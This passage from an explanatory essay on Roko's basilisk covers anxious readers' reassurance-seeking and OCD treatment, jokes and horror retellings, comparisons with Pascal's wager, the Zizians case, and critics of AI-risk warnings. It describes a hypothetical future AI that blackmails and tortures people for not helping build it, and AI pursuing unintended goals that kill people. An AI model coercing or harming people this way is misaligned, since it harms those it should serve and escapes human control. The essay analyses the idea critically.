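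Even the standard reassurance leaves room for worry. Yudkowsky wrote his 2014 rebuttal "with some reluctance" because somebody might use it to repair the argument, and he added that there were other obstacles he would not discuss. This is consistent with his views on information hazards, but to an anxious reader it suggests that the experts know something worse. Beneath the moderator's own post, an automatic list of later posts that link to it includes one from April 2026 called "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans". It had a score of −8, so LessWrong users evidently disliked it, but anyone who scrolls down for more reassurance will see the title.

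The psychologist Jordan Karr, writing on the International OCD Foundation's blog in July 2026, lists endlessly searching Reddit for answers to existential questions among the traps for people with OCD. The standard treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which a person faces the feared thought and resists the compulsion that usually follows. Karr suggests setting a timer for five minutes before looking for reassurance and gradually making the delay longer, going for a walk without a phone, and responding to the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". Clients may also write out the worst case in full without asking anyone whether it is true.

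That last exercise is nearly the opposite of LessWrong's advice. In 2010 Yudkowsky advised people not to think in detail about AIs that might blackmail them, and the moderator also argues that if some edge case were dangerous, thinking about it would make things worse. This may be right as decision theory, but it could backfire as advice to an anxious person, because it presents having the thought as the danger, and people who are trying not to think about something have to keep checking whether they are.

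The moderator's practical suggestions are closer to Karr's. They include sleeping, exercising, seeing a therapist, and asking a friend to talk the problem through for a couple of hours, in at most two conversations. This limit allows for one serious explanation without promising an answer to every later doubt. The moderator admits to not knowing what works, and had never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. But people who recover have little reason to return to say so, and the 2016 survey suggests that most do recover.

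One clear explanation is probably worth giving to most frightened readers. If someone on LessWrong or r/RokosBasilisk comes back with a fifth edge case, another rebuttal is unlikely to reassure them when the first four did not, and it would be kinder to talk about the worrying instead.

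## How do jokers, believers and critics of AI risk use the story?

Most people who hear of the basilisk never seriously worry about it, and many pass it on because it is fun to tell.

### A joke that endangers the listener

Unlike most ghost stories, Roko's basilisk threatens the listener. The threat applies only to people who know about it, so anyone who tells the story can pretend to have doomed whoever hears it. A blogger at Last Word on Nothing asks readers, "have I put YOU in mortal danger?" The blogger then adds that telling them about the AI makes it slightly more likely to exist, and so makes their punishment more likely too.

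Chain letters work in a similar way. The writer threatens readers with bad luck unless they copy the letter and pass it on. Roko's AI wanted money instead, but in the joking versions, telling others about it can count as helping.

A closer relative is The Game, a mind game in which the only aim is to avoid thinking about The Game. Anyone who thinks of it loses and has to announce the loss, which makes everyone in earshot lose too. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists Know Your Meme's entry on The Game among its references. Neither joke requires belief, since people can lose The Game while thinking it silly and can enjoy telling a friend that the basilisk has doomed him without believing it.

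The most elaborate version of the joke comes from a horror website, The Ghost In My Machine. In *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, Lucia (2017) wrote up the basilisk as a file for an agency that captures monsters, with headings such as "Modus operandi" and "Containment". The layout resembles that of the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site about such an agency. In the file, the monster is the idea itself, which wants people to think about it and has won as soon as they do. Containing it would require every thinking creature to forget it, but nobody can warn others without mentioning it. Lucia also suggests that the deletion of Roko's post was part of the monster's plan. The file ends by advising readers not to think about the subject, then telling them it is too late.

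Lucia's version keeps little of Roko's argument. Lucia's AI is "malevolent", whereas Roko worried that an AI designed to be good might torture its own supporters. Lucia also adapts Newcomb's problem, putting "Helping To Create The Superhuman AI" in one of the boxes, and then writes that a person who leaves that box alone is presumably safe. Taken literally, this reverses the threat. The reversal hardly matters to the story, because a horror reader only needs to know that thinking about the AI is dangerous.

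By September 2025, some jokes no longer mentioned the danger. Rocco Basilico (also spelled Bassilico) was the chief wearables officer of the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica and worked on Ray-Ban smart glasses with Meta. On 18 September, a user of X shared a video of him and joked that his name was "rokos basilisk" and that he was making AI "that you put on your body". According to Caldwell, the post got more than 10,000 likes in a day, and a similar one got more than 3,000. Grimes had reportedly waited three years for anyone to understand her pun, so the name was evidently much better known by 2025, at least among people on X who follow AI news.

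People also joke that they say "please" to chatbots so that the machines will spare them later, though someone who says it may just be polite. The joke differs from the basilisk because it needs only an AI that remembers rudeness. Roko's AI punishes people for not helping to create it, and its threat depends on their having predicted it. Thanking a chatbot every day would not protect someone who had never given money to AI research.

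### Implicit religion and Pascal's wager

Singler calls the basilisk an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. It interests her because it came from people who saw themselves as religion's opponents. LessWrong users wanted to perfect human rationality and often used religion as an example of irrationality. Yet Singler argues that they came to expect a superintelligence with a will of its own, and told stories about it that resemble much older religious ones. Roko's AI, for example, judges people by what they did in life, and in the usual version it brings them back after death to punish them.

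Singler also told Last Word on Nothing that utilitarianism's emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience". Roko's post is a fair example, since he thought a utilitarian would accept punishing some donors unjustly for the sake of the many people an earlier AI could save.

The basilisk's similarity to Pascal's wager is mostly in the arithmetic. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that belief in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Popular versions add the risk of hell. Suppose that a loss of size L has probability p, and that avoiding it requires a sacrifice of size c. The sacrifice is worth making whenever p × L is greater than c. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. People who fear the basilisk often reason this way. The best-known reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish you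 for worshipping this one, and it works against them too, because a rival AI might punish you for helping the first.

But the comparison with Pascal's wager fails in several ways. Roko's AI will exist only if people build it, whereas no bet affects whether Pascal's God exists. People can therefore refuse to build the AI, which was Roko's own conclusion, and the wager offers no equivalent option.

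Disbelief also has opposite effects in the two arguments. Pascal's unbeliever is the one taking the risk, but the person who laughs at Roko's AI is safe. A missionary who believes in hell has every reason to spread the word, while a sincere believer in the basilisk ought to keep quiet. (There is an old joke about a hunter who asks a missionary whether he would have gone to hell if he had never heard of God. The missionary says no. "Then why did you tell me?")

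In traditional Christian teaching, God punishes sinners because they deserve it, whereas Roko's AI punishes people only to influence what they did earlier. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the AI would bluff.

Singler's description seems to fit expectations about superintelligence better than it fits attitudes to the basilisk. Only about 5% of respondents to the 2016 survey accepted Roko's argument. Such low acceptance of a doctrine of hell would be unusual in a religion, although many churchgoers don't believe in hell either. The resemblance to religion may explain why people find the prediction of a superintelligence compelling, but it doesn't make the prediction false, because whether one is coming depends on the technology.

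### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The best-known case of lasting fear is Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help save the world. Beam (2025) reports in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world.

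LaSota expected to suffer for getting in the way of unfriendly AIs. In Beam's summary of the basilisk, the AI instead tortures people who did not help create it, so engineers should hurry up and build it. Her fear is closer to Roko's original post in that the people in danger are those trying to save the world, but Roko's torturer was a Friendly AI that tortured them to get more help. In LaSota's version the only escape was to give up on saving the world, whereas someone who believed the popular version could escape by helping to build the AI.

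Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a hub of the rationalist community. She met LaSota at a workshop in 2016 and remembers long walks on which LaSota agonised over whether her efforts to stop dangerous AI would help or backfire.

LaSota later gathered a small group that outsiders call the Zizians. The authorities link the group to the deaths of six people between 2022 and 2025: a Californian landlord, a US Border Patrol agent, the parents of one member, and two Zizians. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies having formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

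There is little evidence that fear of the basilisk led to the deaths. Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental health problems. The landlord had been trying to evict members of the group who had stopped paying rent. Prosecutors allege that an associate of the group killed him in January 2025 to stop him testifying about an earlier attack.

There may be an indirect connection through decision theory. Beam reports that LaSota became obsessed with an obscure rationalist theory, which she took to mean that one should never back down from a confrontation. Other accounts identify it as timeless decision theory. When Yudkowsky told Roko to ignore acausal blackmail, he was talking about AIs that did not exist, so ignoring them was harmless, but refusing to back down from a landlord or a police officer can have serious consequences. This connection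 rests on LaSota's interpretation of the theory, and nobody has shown that it led to any of the deaths.

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She faces Maryland charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty. A judge granted her lawyers' request for a competency evaluation in the federal case. Fenton (2026) reported in November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would represent herself.

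Other cases do concern the deaths. In June 2026 prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). She had earlier denied any involvement. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the Border Patrol agent and could face the death penalty. Her case had no trial date when VTDigger published *Zizian member tied to Border Patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). None of these prosecutions has reached a verdict.

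### An argument against people who warn about AI

Critics of AI companies also use the basilisk to attack the industry's warnings about AI. In September 2026 two people from the AI company Anthropic warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned. The other put the risk above 10% within a decade. Albert Burneko argued in response, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), that most people in the industry who issue such warnings keep building AI and want the public to accept it as inevitable. He says the public then argues about how to build AI rather than whether to. Burneko calls this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk", which he regards as an invitation to give up on human choice altogether.

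Burneko has a point about the popular version. Gilfoyle in *Silicon Valley* helps the machines because he thinks they are coming anyway. It is also fair to ask why people keep making something they think could kill everyone. But Roko didn't think his AI was inevitable, and he wanted its designers to choose a different goal. Yudkowsky has since co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests he doesn't want the public to accept AI as inevitable. Burneko's charge is more plausible against AI companies than against the forum where the story began.

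*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, quotes Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who offers the basilisk as a sample of the "kind of crazy" beneath talk of superintelligence. Brown grants that some people who fear AI deny believing any version of the story, but he says it still shows what powers rationalists attribute to a superintelligence. The blogger adds that it is the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less".

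Brown's evidence that people took the basilisk seriously includes a sentence from Slate saying that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The 2010 reply mentioned one person who had nightmares, and it mentioned no breakdowns. LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument as soon as Roko posted it. He did not need their approval to post it, since anyone with a few points from other users could publish there.

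In any case, the argument that AI is dangerous does not need the basilisk. In outline, it is that people may build systems far more capable than themselves without knowing how to give them the right goals, and that such a system could do enormous harm while pursuing the wrong ones. The statistician I. J. Good was writing about machines that design better machines, and about the need to keep them under control, in 1965. The two arguments have only one of these assumptions in common:

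| Assumption | Roko's basilisk | The usual case for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AI far more capable than humans | Needed | Needed |
| The AI will have goals that its makers did not intend | Not needed | Needed |
| The AI will punish people for what they did before it existed | Needed | Not needed |
| A simulated copy of you is you | Needed if you die before the AI exists | Not needed |

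You can reject the last two assumptions and still worry about AI. In the usual argument for AI risk, the AI doesn't have to care who helped create it or want to hurt anyone, and people could die because they were in its way.

The critics have a better argument when they question assumptions that LessWrong users did hold. Roko built his argument from ideas that were respectable on the forum, including CEV, timeless decision theory, the view that a copy of you is you, and the duty to give large sums to prevent extinction. Even LessWrong's wiki says that blackmail seems to follow from the decision theory when two agents know each other's exact programs. No human knows a future AI that well, but if a respected member could use these ideas to argue that a future AI might torture people, it is reasonable to ask whether one of them was wrong.

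Roko was asking that himself, and he chose CEV. Following assumptions until they produce something absurd is a normal way to test them, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. This is a good defence of having the discussion, but it explains less well why a few readers were terrified by a conclusion that most people would have taken as proof of a mistake.

Part of the explanation may be how much they already expected of AI. Salamon told Beam that people in her community think AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her criticism is about what such a belief does to the people who hold it, so it would apply even if Roko had never posted anything, and even if they were right about AI.
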